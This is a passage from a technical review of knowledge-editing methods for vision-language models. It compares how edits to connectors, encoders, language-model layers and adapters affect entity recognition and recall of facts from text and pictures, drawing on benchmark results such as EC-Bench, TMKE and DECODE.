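Some of the questions can't separate the two entities. For the edit from County Tipperary to County Waterford, the old-binding question asks whether the place is in Munster (A) or Leinster (B). Waterford is also in Munster, so a perfectly edited model would answer A and be counted as still seeing Tipperary. In another question, the Bee Gees count as Australian and the Clash as English, but a model that recognises the Bee Gees could reasonably answer "England". These are two of only five entries printed in the paper's appendix, so similar faults may be fairly common in the full set.

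A fall in the old-binding score is also hard to interpret, because the scorer checks only whether the model's next token is "A". A model loses the point if it answers "B", but also if it is so overfitted that it starts to write "Joseph Cotten". On MiniGPT-4, KE cut the old-binding score from 73.0% to 25.7%, while the new-binding score fell slightly, from 38.1% to 37.0%. If KE had made the model link the picture to the new entity instead of the old one, the new-binding score should have risen. The edit more likely disrupted the model's ability to answer with a letter.

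Wu and colleagues also find that new-binding scores are generally lower than old-binding scores, and take this as a sign that the model still starts from the old entity. The two scores are hard to compare because one comes from a choice between two letters and the other from open questions with answers several tokens long. With IKE, the new-binding score is higher than the old on three of the four models (63.2% against 45.4% on LLaVA), perhaps because IKE's prompt contains the new name.

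The new-binding questions can be demanding. The one for County Waterford asks what types of political leadership exist in the area next to the pictured place, and the expected answer is a list that mixes Irish parties with "Social democracy". A model could recognise Waterford and still fail to produce that list. Since VLKEB doesn't check that the models know the facts, a low score can also result from missing knowledge.

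Comparing each edited model with its unedited version is more informative than looking at absolute scores, because a preference for option A or a badly written question affects both models. By this measure, MEND changed almost nothing in LLaVA except the name. Old-binding answers changed by 0.1 points and new-binding answers by 1.6, while edit success rose by 67 points. This is good evidence that the edit did not change recognition in any way that affected the model's factual answers, whether the confusion in text comes from a false link or from overfitting.

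### True corrections and newer models

Wu and colleagues introduce the problem with a genuine mistake, in which a model takes a picture of Trump for Biden. Their experiments, however, relabel pictures that do show the old entity. EC-Bench also requires an edit to carry over to other pictures of that entity, so after the edit from Jack Webb to Joseph Cotten, other photographs of Webb should also yield "Joseph Cotten". If every picture of Webb shows Cotten, the simplest conclusion is that the two are the same man. A model that draws this conclusion will fail the confusion probe, which tests it in text, even though EC-Bench requires something close to it for pictures.

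A true correction involves no such conflict. If a model mistakes Messi for Mac Allister in a photograph, the edit should change its answers for pictures of Messi without affecting its answers for pictures of Mac Allister. An experimenter could test for confusion directly by showing the edited model a photograph of Mac Allister and checking that it doesn't call him Messi.

CulturalBind would suit this test well, since it corrects real errors in Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. Nikandrou and colleagues record the wrong answer each model gave before the edit. If a model had called a nadaswaram an oboe, the confusion question would be about oboes, posed both in text and with a picture of a real oboe.

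The published text-only questions ask about the newly taught concept, such as what a nadaswaram looks like. In a sample of 1,419 answers from three models, editing corrected 138, made 123 wrong and left 1,158 unchanged. Recognition edits therefore disturb some text answers in newer models too. But these questions don't mention the old label, so they can't measure how often a corrected model would now call an oboe a nadaswaram.

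## Whether a corrected fact holds in both text and pictures

Suppose a model recognises Messi but still gives his club as Barcelona, whether the question names him or shows his photograph. If the model stores this fact once and uses it for both kinds of question, correcting the answer to one kind should also change the answer to the other.

MC-MKE's fact edits seemed to support the idea that a model uses a single copy of a fact for both text and pictures, though overfitting could explain much of their success. A single copy is doubtful even for text alone, since Hochman and colleagues found that a second set of layers can serve the same function for most facts.

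### The same fact asked in three ways

In *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that models keep separate knowledge for text and pictures. Their data come from *MMKE-Bench*, which covers 2,940 pieces of knowledge with 8,363 images and already includes questions about its edits both with and without a picture. But its entity edits change the picture and the facts together. One replaces a picture of the footballer Zlatan Ibrahimović with one of Wayne Rooney and also changes his nationality and club.

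Fu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the data. In their example about the singer Cher, the pictures still show Cher, and the edit changes only her birth name. They ask for each fact in three ways:

- with the name only ("What is Cher's birth name?")
- with a picture and a question that refers to "the person in the photo"
- with both the picture and the name

For each version, they looked for the neurons in the language model's MLP layers that contribute most to the answer. They used a contribution score from *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformers* (2023). In simplified notation, the score of neuron i for output token t is

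score(i, t) = aᵢ × (wᵢ · uₜ)

Here aᵢ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, wᵢ is the vector that the neuron adds to the model's internal state, and uₜ is the vector for token t in the output vocabulary. A neuron with a high score makes the model more likely to write t next.

In InstructBLIP, the overlap between the top neurons for the name and the top neurons for the picture was only 0.018 for the top 50 and 0.022 for the top 1,000. The overlap between the neurons for the picture alone and those for the picture with the name was about 0.93, so adding the name to a picture barely changed the set of neurons. In Qwen-VL, the overlap between text and picture neurons was higher, around 0.3.

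### Edits that work only with the picture

If the two sets of neurons hold separate facts, an edit made with a picture should leave the text answer unchanged. Fu and colleagues call this "editing decoupling failure". The table shows how often edited models gave the new answer, measured by exact match. The FiNE method finds influential neurons and changes only those. Locality is the average similarity between the model's answers to unrelated questions before and after the edit.

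| Model | Method | With picture | Text only | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | SERAC | 99.58% | 26.55% | 99.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | FiNE | 97.01% | 92.74% | 31.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | fine-tuning | 99.98% | 99.72% | 20.7 |
| InstructBLIP | SERAC | 99.63% | 28.10% | 99.8 |
| InstructBLIP | FiNE | 86.46% | 68.33% | 44.5 |
| InstructBLIP | fine-tuning | 99.39% | 98.24% | 26.5 |
| Qwen-VL | SERAC | 99.76% | 27.75% | 97.1 |
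| Qwen-VL | FiNE | 92.28% | 79.84% | 18.5 |
| Qwen-VL | fine-tuning | 98.83% | 98.21% | 3.9 |

SERAC has by far the largest gap, probably because its classifier failed to match most text-only questions with an edit stored alongside a picture. SERAC does not change the model's weights, so this gap is not evidence of where the model stores facts.

Fine-tuning worked almost perfectly in both text and pictures, so an edit made with a picture can change the text answer. This weakens the claim that the model stores the fact separately for each. It isn't good evidence for a single copy either, because such low locality suggests the same overfitting as in MC-MKE's fact edits.

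FiNE is more informative because it changes selected weights. Its text-only scores are lower than its picture scores by 4 points on LLaVA, 12 on Qwen-VL and 18 on InstructBLIP. Some loss would be normal even without switching from picture to text. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, found that 28.6% of edits that worked on the original question failed on rewordings or other suitable images. But on InstructBLIP, FiNE lost only about 4 points on variations of the picture question, so removing the picture seems to cause an extra loss there.

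### DECODE's two-stage repair

Fu and colleagues' own method, DECODE, edits the two sets of neurons one after the other. It selects the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each form in InstructBLIP and the 40 highest-scoring in the other two models. For each selected neuron, it learns a small vector z to add to the neuron's output weights:

new wᵢ = wᵢ + zᵢ

One stage trains the picture neurons on the picture question, and the other trains the text neurons on the text question. The training loss in each stage has two parts:

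loss = −log P(new answer | question) + λ × (change in the model's output distribution)

The second part is meant to protect other knowledge, and λ sets its weight. The best order depends on the model.

| Model | Neurons edited so far | With picture | Text only | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | picture | 84.03% | 86.72% | 46.3 |
| InstructBLIP | picture, then text | 91.69% | 96.27% | 45.8 |
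| LLaVA-1.5 | picture | 88.52% | 63.88% | 49.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | text | 25.83% | 65.94% | 72.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | text, then picture | 91.05% | 94.49% | 55.0 |

After both editing stages, the models usually gave the new answer with the picture and in text. On Qwen-VL, DECODE scored 97.59% with the picture and 92.69% in text, with an average locality, which measures how well unrelated answers are preserved, of 81.2. The edits affected unrelated answers more in the other two models. On LLaVA, editing the picture neurons after the text neurons reduced locality from 72.5 to 55.0, so unrelated answers changed considerably, though less than with FiNE or fine-tuning.

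The first row is the hardest to reconcile with separate storage. Fu and colleagues used only picture questions to edit only InstructBLIP's picture neurons, yet the model then gave the new answer to 86.72% of the text questions, slightly more than for the picture questions. The picture neurons barely overlap with the text neurons. General damage to the model may explain part of this result, since locality was only 46.3. Asking the edited model for another singer's birth name would show how much it explains.

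### Separate facts or separate readout

The contribution score may also miss the neurons that store the fact, because it picks out neurons that help to write the answer. In the usual account of text recall, the model adds facts about Messi at the last token of his name and extracts the club later, at the end of the prompt. A score taken only at the last token of the prompt would not count a neuron that supplied the club at his name. A small overlap could therefore mean that the model reads out one fact in two ways.

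Fu and colleagues' example neurons support this reading. For a question about the Angora rabbit's origin, InstructBLIP's top text neuron promotes the names of many countries, such as England, Australia and Germany, which would help with almost any question about countries. The top picture neuron promotes "hole", "golf" and "course", which have no obvious connection with the rabbit. One failed DECODE edit was supposed to teach the model that the common yellowthroat, a bird, is a New World warbler. The selected text neuron promoted "war", "Ward" and "Walker", so it apparently helped to write the first letters of "warbler" and had little to do with the bird.

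Different neurons can also perform the same function. Nikankin and colleagues compared the parts of three models that matter for text and picture versions of the same tasks. After correcting for chance, the overlap was 12% at the question tokens and 38% at the last token. Despite this low overlap, the models performed almost as well when the researchers swapped the text parts for the picture parts at those positions.

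The parts had almost no overlap at the positions of the picture or the name itself, and swapping them there reduced performance to the level of random parts. This could mean that the model stores separate facts for pictures and names, since models recall much of what they know about an entity at those positions. It could also be because recognising a face and reading a name are different tasks.

The evidence for partly separate routes is therefore better than the evidence for separate copies of each fact.

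### Text edits tested with pictures

In *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?* (2025), Fang, Wang and colleagues edited models using text alone, then asked them about pictures. For example, they changed the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* from John Fowles to William Gibson, then showed the model a picture of the book and asked who wrote it. If such edits carried over to pictures, developers could correct multimodal models with text, which is much more plentiful than suitable pictures.

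The paper's benchmark, TMKE (Transitivity of Multimodal Knowledge Editing), extends MQuAKE with pictures from Google, as MC-MKE does. It has 2,352 training examples and 1,324 test examples, covering 101 types of entity. The paper tests five methods on BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, and describes the results as largely consistent across the three. The table gives LLaVA's scores. "Stability" is the score on the same question about another entity, such as who wrote *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where the edit should not change the answer.

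| Method | Edited and tested in text | Edited in text, tested with picture | Stability with picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.3 | 30.7 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 |
| MEND | 98.6 | 67.9 | 46.1 |
| SERAC | 90.0 | 26.1 | 14.4 |
| ROME | 97.8 | 30.6 | 57.9 |

The two methods whose edits carried over almost perfectly from text to pictures also had low stability, meaning that they changed answers about other entities. A model that answers "William Gibson" whenever it sees a book would pass the picture test but name the wrong author for *To Kill a Mockingbird*. IKE's prompt also contains the new answer, so the model can copy it. ROME affected answers about other entities the least, but its edits mostly failed to carry over to pictures.

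ROME's failure could occur even if the model stores only one copy of the fact. ROME changes how a layer responds to the subject's name, and the picture question does not contain the name. If the model identifies the book only after that layer, the correction would not take effect.

Fang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the neurons. Instead of the contribution score, they used a method called Knowledge Neurons, which gradually raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and measures the effect on the probability of the answer. They then calculated how many of the neurons behind the picture answer also mattered for the text answer:

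overlap = (neurons important for both questions) / (neurons important for the picture question)

When the neurons used for the text and picture questions had an overlap of at least 0.15, ROME's text edits changed 75.74% of the picture answers. When the overlap was 0.05 or less, they changed only 1.52%. This suggests that a text edit carries over when the two questions use some of the same neurons.

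But misrecognition could produce the same pattern. If LLaVA doesn't recognise the cover, it wouldn't be expected to use the neurons that recall who wrote *The French Lieutenant's Woman*, and correcting that fact won't help. The paper doesn't describe excluding pictures that the models failed to recognise. Fang and colleagues did ask "What is the book in the image?" in their neuron analysis, so splitting the results by the answers would be a simple check. It is also unclear whether they measured the overlap before or after the ROME edit. If after, a successful edit might itself have increased the overlap by giving the two questions the same answer.

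Fine-tuning succeeded on more than 99% of the picture questions in both groups. Only about 2–3% of the neurons that mattered for naming the subject also mattered for the fine-tuned model's factual answer. Fang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a shortcut from the question's wording to the answer and was relying less on the picture.

### Forgetting a fact in one form

*Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies machine unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. It avoids the recognition problem by using 250 entities that the Qwen3-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision families could recognise from both names and pictures. The team used either text or pictures to train models to forget facts about these entities, then tested both forms with new pictures.

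The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B before and after full training with NPO, the method that removed the most knowledge. The last column covers facts about entities that the model was supposed to remember.

| Trained to forget with | Tested with | Target facts | Facts about other entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| text | text | 85.1% → 49.8% | 82.3% → 67.4% |
| text | pictures | 82.6% → 71.0% | 80.8% → 68.9% |
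| pictures | pictures | 82.6% → 45.2% | 80.8% → 66.1% |
| pictures | text | 85.1% → 62.9% | 82.3% → 69.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that forgetting carries over in both directions, but better from pictures to text. The last column suggests a larger difference between the two directions. After training with text, accuracy on picture questions fell by 11.6 points for the target facts and 11.9 points for the others, so general damage could account for the whole effect. In this direction, accuracy on the target facts never fell by more than 2.6 points beyond the others in any of the eight combinations of method and training type. From pictures to text, the extra fall was 9.7 points with full NPO training and between 1.0 and 10.9 across the eight combinations, which looks like real but partial carry-over.

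The comparison is imperfect because the other entities are related to the targets, so some of their loss may be forgetting that spread from the targets. Unlearning also suppresses an answer without replacing it with a correct one. Still, these models are newer than those in DECODE and TMKE, and they show the same imbalance as LLaVA did under DECODE. In that test, editing the picture neurons changed 63.88% of text answers, but editing the text neurons changed only 25.83% of picture answers.

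Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, found the same imbalance when they taught Gemma 3 4B the names of 100 invented people from either photographs or written descriptions. The model could partly name people in the form it had not trained on, and transfer was better from images to text than from text to images. Larger versions of Gemma learned more names but carried over roughly the same proportion of them. This is only indirect evidence about correcting facts, because a name attached to an appearance is closer to an image-entity binding than to a fact about a known person.

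The imbalance may arise because the model identifies the entity in a picture only in its later layers. Training on pictures may mainly change the layers after that point, which text questions also pass through. Training on names can change earlier layers, where the model has not yet identified the entity in a picture, so the change has no identity to act on. None of these studies tests this explanation directly.

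### From edited text to generated images

In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) made text edits to three models that can both write and draw pictures. For example, they edited a model to make apples blue instead of red, then asked for a picture without mentioning the colour. Their benchmark, UniKE, contains 2,971 edit subjects. On one class of edits, the models produced the first token of the new answer in up to about 92% of cases, but the best overall score for showing the new fact in a picture was only 18.5%.

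When the model first wrote down what it knew about the subject, the best image score rose to 28.3%. So in some cases the edit had changed the model's text but would not have changed the picture without this step. Gao and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the signal passed from the language model to the image generator, in which the edit's effect can be too weak or poorly aligned. This resembles failed access, except that the output is a picture. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know? (2026)* reports the reverse problem, in which facts that models learn through image-generation training are only partly available when they answer text-only questions.

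### Diagnosing a one-sided correction

Suppose a text edit changes Messi's club in a model from Barcelona to Inter Miami. The model now answers correctly when the question names him, but still gets his club wrong when shown his photograph. The correct text answer makes missing knowledge a less likely cause of the error, and the wrong club the model gives is a further clue.

If the model still answers "Barcelona" when shown the photograph after the text edit, it has probably recognised Messi and recalled the old fact. The edit has corrected the fact in text, but the model fails to access the correction from the photograph, so teaching it to recognise more photographs of him would not help. If it answers "Liverpool", it may have mistaken him for Mac Allister before the edit too, and the text edit could not have corrected that. An identity probe on the same photograph can check either explanation.

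When an edit made with a photograph of Messi corrects the answer about the picture but the text answer stays wrong, misrecognition can't explain the remaining error, because the text question contains no picture. The edit may have changed only how the model recalls the fact from pictures, or it may have tied "Inter Miami" to that photograph or to the wording of the question. Testing other photographs of Messi, a reworded question and photographs of other footballers would help to distinguish these possibilities.

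## Which component an edit should target

If a model calls Messi "Mac Allister" in a photograph but gives the right club when the question names Messi, the error is misrecognition, and the repair requires choosing which weights to change. On MC-MKE, tuning the connector made a new identity carry over to facts better than tuning the language model did, but that comparison covered only the language model's last layer. Wu and colleagues repeated EC-Bench's edits at several depths of the language model and on the vision side, and ran the same three probes each time.

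### Moving the edit through LLaVA

When LLaVA-1.5's language model was fine-tuned one layer at a time, editing deeper layers caused more confusion, meaning that the edited model more often gave the new entity's name in answer to a text-only question about the old one. The confusion rate changed little across the first few layers, climbed in the middle of the network and came close to 100% near the output. Edits to layer 0 were slightly less successful, probably because every later layer depends on it.

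Wu and colleagues think the curve steepens at the layers where the entity's identity becomes fixed. If so, an edit before those layers would change which entity the model identifies in the picture, and an edit after them would change the facts it outputs about an entity it has already identified. The location fits other evidence that LLaVA models identify pictured entities from the middle layers onwards. But the confusion questions contain no picture, so the curve can't directly show where the model identifies a pictured entity, and overfitting near the output could also cause the steepening.

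Comparing edit locations across all the probes is more useful. The scores below are percentages for LLaVA-1.5, and the last column shows how far the model's answers about other pictures stayed the same.

| Method | Part edited | Edit success | Confusion | Old binding | New binding | Locality, other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 32.4 | 26.1 | 92.2 | 40.4 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | connector | 99.9 | 26.1 | 51.2 | 54.6 | 18.8 |
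| Fine-tuning | layer 5 | 99.5 | 45.1 | 68.8 | 53.4 | 38.7 |
| Fine-tuning | layer 31 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 72.3 | 33.7 | 24.3 |
| MEND | connector | 70.7 | 26.1 | 87.6 | 54.3 | 48.1 |
| MEND | layers 15–17 | 98.6 | 59.7 | 92.6 | 43.9 | 97.2 |
| MEND | layers 29–31 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 38.8 | 86.8 |

The paper calls layer 5 "shallow", but also layers 15–17, which are in the middle of a 32-layer network. In MiniGPT-4, "shallow" means layer 10 for fine-tuning and layers 1–3 for MEND. The advice to edit shallow layers therefore covers about half of the language model.

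Connector edits have the best confusion score because they leave it at the unedited model's 26.1%. Confusion is measured with text-only questions, which never pass through the vision encoder or the connector, so no change to either can affect the answers. Even filling the connector with random numbers would have given the same score. The score does show that these edits are safe for text, but it is no evidence that they corrected the model's recognition.

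The new-binding score, which uses the picture to test facts about the new entity, rose by 14 points when fine-tuning changed the connector and by 13 when it changed layer 5 of the language model, but fell by nearly 7 when it changed the last layer. On this measure, whether the edit targets an early or late part of the model matters more than whether it targets the connector or the language model. MC-MKE's poor results for the language model may be due more to its last layer than to the language model as a whole.

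The old-binding score is harder to interpret. With only two options, 51.2% could mean that the connector edit worked on about half of the pictures or that the edited model chose at random. MEND's connector edits raised the new-binding score by 14 points but lowered the old-binding score by less than 5. If both probes measured which entity the model recognizes, the two scores should have moved by more similar amounts.

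### Encoder edits and connector edits

"Vision side" refers to different components in different models. Wu and colleagues edited the connector in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 but the encoder in Qwen-VL and mPLUG-Owl2. All four fine-tuning edits succeeded on at least 99.9% of the original questions.

| Model | Part fine-tuned | Old binding | New binding | Locality, other pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
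| LLaVA-1.5 | connector (projector) | 92.2 → 51.2 | 40.4 → 54.6 | 18.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | connector (Q-Former) | 73.0 → 65.5 | 38.1 → 39.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen-VL | encoder (last MLP) | 72.6 → 35.0 | 31.7 → 32.1 | 4.0 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | encoder | 84.7 → 29.4 | 43.8 → 52.3 | 11.8 |

Neither the connector nor the encoder is consistently the better component to edit. Editing the connector clearly raised the new-binding score in one model, and editing the encoder did so in another, but the score hardly moved in the other two models. In Qwen-VL, the old-binding score halved without any real gain in the use of the new identity, and almost every answer about other pictures changed. The edit probably did more to damage the model's vision than to link the photograph to the new identity.

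The damage also reaches further than the paper suggests. Wu and colleagues say that the other pictures show visually similar entities, but their example for the edit to the photograph of the actor Jack Webb is a picture representing the University of Florida. Correcting one photograph of Messi is not worth an edit that damages most of the model's answers about other pictures.

Some of this damage to unrelated answers may come from the strength of the edits rather than their location. The encoder edits used 25 training steps, compared with 10 for LLaVA's connector, and a learning rate 10 to 20 times higher. In MC-MKE, LLaVA-OV kept 83% of its unrelated answers after a connector edit, which also suggests that such edits can do less damage. However, MC-MKE's unrelated questions differ from the edit in more ways than EC-Bench's, which often ask what a picture shows, as the edit does.

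MEND's vision-side results for MiniGPT-4 are probably a mistake. In the table that compares edit locations, all eight scores are identical to those for fine-tuning, so the row looks like a copy. The appendix repeats the comparison using the probabilities that the models assigned to the reference answers, and there fine-tuning scores 99.9% on the edit question while MEND scores 81.9%. This leaves LLaVA-1.5 as the only model with a usable comparison of locations for MEND.

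### Editing image tokens inside the language model

An edit can also change the image tokens after they have entered the language model. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, built an editor called VisEdit that works this way. They first measured how much each layer of LLaVA-1.5 contributed to a key word in the answer, such as "bear", and found that later layers contributed more. Then they added noise to one image token at a time and measured the effect on the next layer's attention output at the last token of the prompt:

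contribution = ½ × (1 − cosine similarity of the attention output with and without noise)

In the layers that contributed most to the answer, the image tokens with the largest effect were those covering the object in question. Chen and colleagues infer that the model gathers the meaning of the question in its early layers and reads the relevant part of the picture in later ones. They therefore placed a small trained network, an adapter, just before the layers with high contributions. It leaves the model's own weights unchanged and adjusts each image token:

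new image vector = old image vector + edit signal × intensity

The edit signal comes from running the model on the edit's picture, question and new answer. A second small network sets an intensity between 0 and 1 for each part of the picture, according to how relevant that part is to the edited question.

On MMEdit's question-answering task, VisEdit reached 98.8% reliability on BLIP-2 and 96.0% on LLaVA-1.5, and preserved 92.3% and 94.1% of their answers to unrelated questions about pictures, respectively. Its text locality is perfect by design, as with the connector edits, because a text-only prompt has no image tokens to adjust.

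Chen and colleagues also tried the adapter at seven different layers of BLIP-2. Reliability was 95.1% at layer 0, peaked at 98.8% at layer 19 and fell to 86.2% at layer 30. They had chosen layer 19 from the attribution results, so those results did predict the best of the seven layers. But reliability at every layer they tried up to layer 25 was within four points of the peak.

It is unclear whether VisEdit changes what the model recognises. In one example, the edit makes LLaVA say that a man on a skateboard is playing football. The model still attends to the skateboard region afterwards, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the adapter has turned the representation of the skateboard into one of football. But the edit signal already contains the word "football", so the adapter may only have written the answer into the image tokens for later layers to copy. Asking what equipment the man is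 using would help to distinguish these explanations, but MMEdit has no such follow-up questions.

*Visual-Oriented Fine-Grained Knowledge Editing for MultiModal Large Language Models* (2024) similarly criticizes earlier benchmarks because an editor could succeed on them by changing only the language model, for example by replacing "bird" with "kite". Fine-tuning scores show that such tests provide little evidence about which component to edit. In the 2025 supplement to that paper, fine-tuning reached a reliability of 84.0% in LLaVA-NeXT's language model and 85.7% on its visual side. Chen and colleagues got 31.8% and 31.7% for the same comparison on LLaVA-1.5. Differences in models, data and training settings between the two papers affected reliability far more than the choice of side did.

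### Separate adapters for text and images

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DualEdit*, extended VisEdit with a second adapter, for the text tokens. They added noise to the text tokens or the image tokens at different layers of LLaVA-1.5 and found that the output was most sensitive to text noise and image noise at different depths, so DualEdit edits text tokens at layer 16 and image tokens at layer 19. A gate compares the vector at the last token of a new prompt with the corresponding vector for the edit, and activates the adapters only if the two are similar enough.

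The table gives percentage scores on MMEdit's question-answering task. The paper introduces the ungated scores for single adapters as part of its analysis of LLaVA-1.5, but their reliability values match those it later gives for BLIP-2.

| Tokens edited | Reliability | Locality with pictures, no gate | Locality with pictures, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| text, layer 16 | 97.8 | 71.3 | 99.9 |
| image, layer 19 | 95.9 | 78.0 | 99.9 |
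| both | 98.3 | 72.0 | 99.9 |

The editing results give little support for choosing those exact layers. Between layers 16 and 19, reliability varied by less than 0.1 points for text tokens and by less than 0.25 for image tokens. Larger moves had more effect, with reliability falling to 55.0% when both adapters were at layer 30 with no gate. With the adapters at layers 1 and 2, reliability was still 93.5%, but the model kept only 31.3% of its answers to unrelated questions about pictures.

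Whether editing text tokens or image tokens worked better depended on the task. For questions, editing text tokens was slightly more reliable. For captions, editing image tokens alone reached 94.0% reliability, compared with 82.6% for text tokens alone. A caption has to describe the whole picture, so it may depend more on the image tokens than a short answer does.

The gate accounts for nearly all of DualEdit's protection of other answers, and it would protect them wherever the adapters were placed. Like SERAC's classifier, it decides when an edit applies but does not improve the edit itself. These locality tests were also easy, because both the picture and the question are unrelated to the edit. After a correction to Messi's photograph, a gate should apply the edit to "Which club does this man play for?" when the picture shows Messi but not when it shows Mac Allister. Shi and colleagues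 did not test such pairs.

### Where information is found and where edits work

All these methods assume to some extent that the best place to edit is where a measurement finds the relevant information. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) challenged this assumption for text-only models. It examined causal tracing, in which an experimenter corrupts the subject's name in a prompt, restores the model's original internal vectors at one place at a time, and checks where this brings the answer back. The layers that tracing identified did not predict which layer was best to edit. The paper concludes that tracing shows where a model carries a fact while processing a prompt, not where changing the weights will best alter that fact. Tracing was still useful for choosing a position in the prompt, since edits at the subject's last token work better on average.

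The mismatch varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied LLaDA and Dream, two text models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing scores and editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across LLaDA's layers but only 0.33 across Dream's, because edits to Dream still worked well in layers where the tracing scores had already fallen.

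*Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) provides the most direct evidence for models that accept images. Basu, Grayson and colleagues found that adding noise to hundreds of image tokens disrupted LLaVA too much for tracing to work, so they corrupted the question instead. With a picture of the Space Needle, they changed "Which city is this building located in?" to a question about the Taj Mahal, which the model could answer without the picture. They then copied vectors from the original run into the corrupted one and measured how much the probability of "Seattle" recovered. The first four MLP layers mattered most in LLaVA-7B, while layers 4 to 7 mattered most in its underlying language model, which answered questions that named their subjects.

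The method could make early layers look important even if the fact came from elsewhere. The two prompts differ only in the words for the building, so restoring the early vectors at those words partly restores the original question. This can't fully explain the result, because the same procedure pointed to later layers in the text-only model. Still, early recall is hard to reconcile with the evidence that LLaVA models identify pictured entities late.

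Basu and colleagues then used the result to design an editor, MultEdit. It changes the output matrix W of one early MLP layer. If k is the layer's input at the last token of "this building", and z is an output that makes the right answer likely, the new matrix is the one that minimises

‖W · k − z‖² + λ × ‖W − old W‖²

The first term makes the layer produce z for this input, and the second keeps the matrix close to its old values. On about 450 questions that LLaVA had answered wrongly, editing layer 2 raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82. For reworded questions, the probability rose to 0.76. Accuracy on unrelated questions fell by about 1.5%.

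Edits to the early layers worked best, as tracing had suggested, but edits to the middle and late layers also worked to some extent. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the original fact. The same is true of recognition, since training only LLaVA's connector improved the model's naming even though the connector was already passing on the information.

Basu and colleagues didn't check whether LLaVA had recognised the places and people in the pictures, so MultEdit may have corrected misrecognition, misrecall or both. Their generality test rewords the question but uses no new pictures of the same building. New pictures matter because, according to *Beyond Binary Edits* (2026), edits to a model's weights often fail to carry over to varied pictures and wordings even when they succeed on the original question and leave unrelated answers unchanged.

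### From diagnosis to repair

The table pairs each diagnosis with a possible change to the model and with a repair that leaves its weights alone.

| Diagnosis | Possible repair | Evidence for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrecognition | edit the connector or an early layer of the language model | new-binding score on LLaVA-1.5 rose from 40.4% to 54.6% (connector) or 53.4% (layer 5) | most answers about other pictures changed |
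| Misrecognition | put the entity's name in the prompt | the name corrected 84.9% of misrecognitions on ViQuAE | someone else has to identify the entity |
| Wrong or missing fact | edit MLP layers of the language model, using both text and picture | MultEdit raised the probability of right answers from 0.07 to 0.82; DECODE's two-stage edits worked in both forms | MultEdit's test included no check of recognition; overfitting can produce similar scores |
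| Wrong or missing fact | put the fact in the prompt | supplying facts gave the largest share of the gain in Vo and colleagues' routing test | the model may only copy the answer; a wrong identity brings in the wrong facts |
| Failed access | make the identity available to the early MLP layers | inserting those layers' outputs from a text run corrected 35% of errors, against 16% at a random position | needs the name and a second run; changes no weights |
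| Failed access | have the model name the entity before it answers | closed the gap for both Pixtral models and GPT-4o | did not help LLaVA-1.5-7B; a wrong name leads to a wrong fact |

When a model confuses Messi with Mac Allister, editing the connector makes sense only if the encoder has captured the details that distinguish them. Otherwise the encoder needs improving, but encoder edits were among the most destructive in EC-Bench. When a model fails to recognise many entities, there is better evidence for ordinary training on labelled pictures, which worked well for LLaVA on ImageNet classes, than for any single edit.

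EC-Bench also allows a rough comparison between changing weights and adding information to the prompt. IKE, which only changes the prompt, had the highest new-binding score on three of the four models and was within 0.1 points of the highest on the other. Its scores ranged from 50.1% to 64.8%, while no edit on the vision side exceeded 54.6%. IKE also disturbed most answers about other pictures, but these side effects are easier to contain because a system can leave out the added information when the question concerns someone else. To do that reliably, however, the system would have to tell which photographs show Messi, which means it would already have solved the recognition problem.

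For a wrong fact, the evidence favours editing the language model, mostly because the same error appears on text-only questions, which use no other component. Which layer to edit is much less certain. The edit should use both the name and the photograph, since a correction made with only one may not carry over to the other.

Failed access is the diagnosis that least clearly points to an edit. None of these studies has shown that a lasting change to particular weights restores access to everything a model knows about a pictured entity. Editing the model to answer "Inter Miami" when it sees Messi would target a fact it already has, and wouldn't help with his birthplace, his former clubs or any other fact it can recall from his name but not from his face. Asking the model to name him first gives it a way to recall all of these facts, if it gets the name right.
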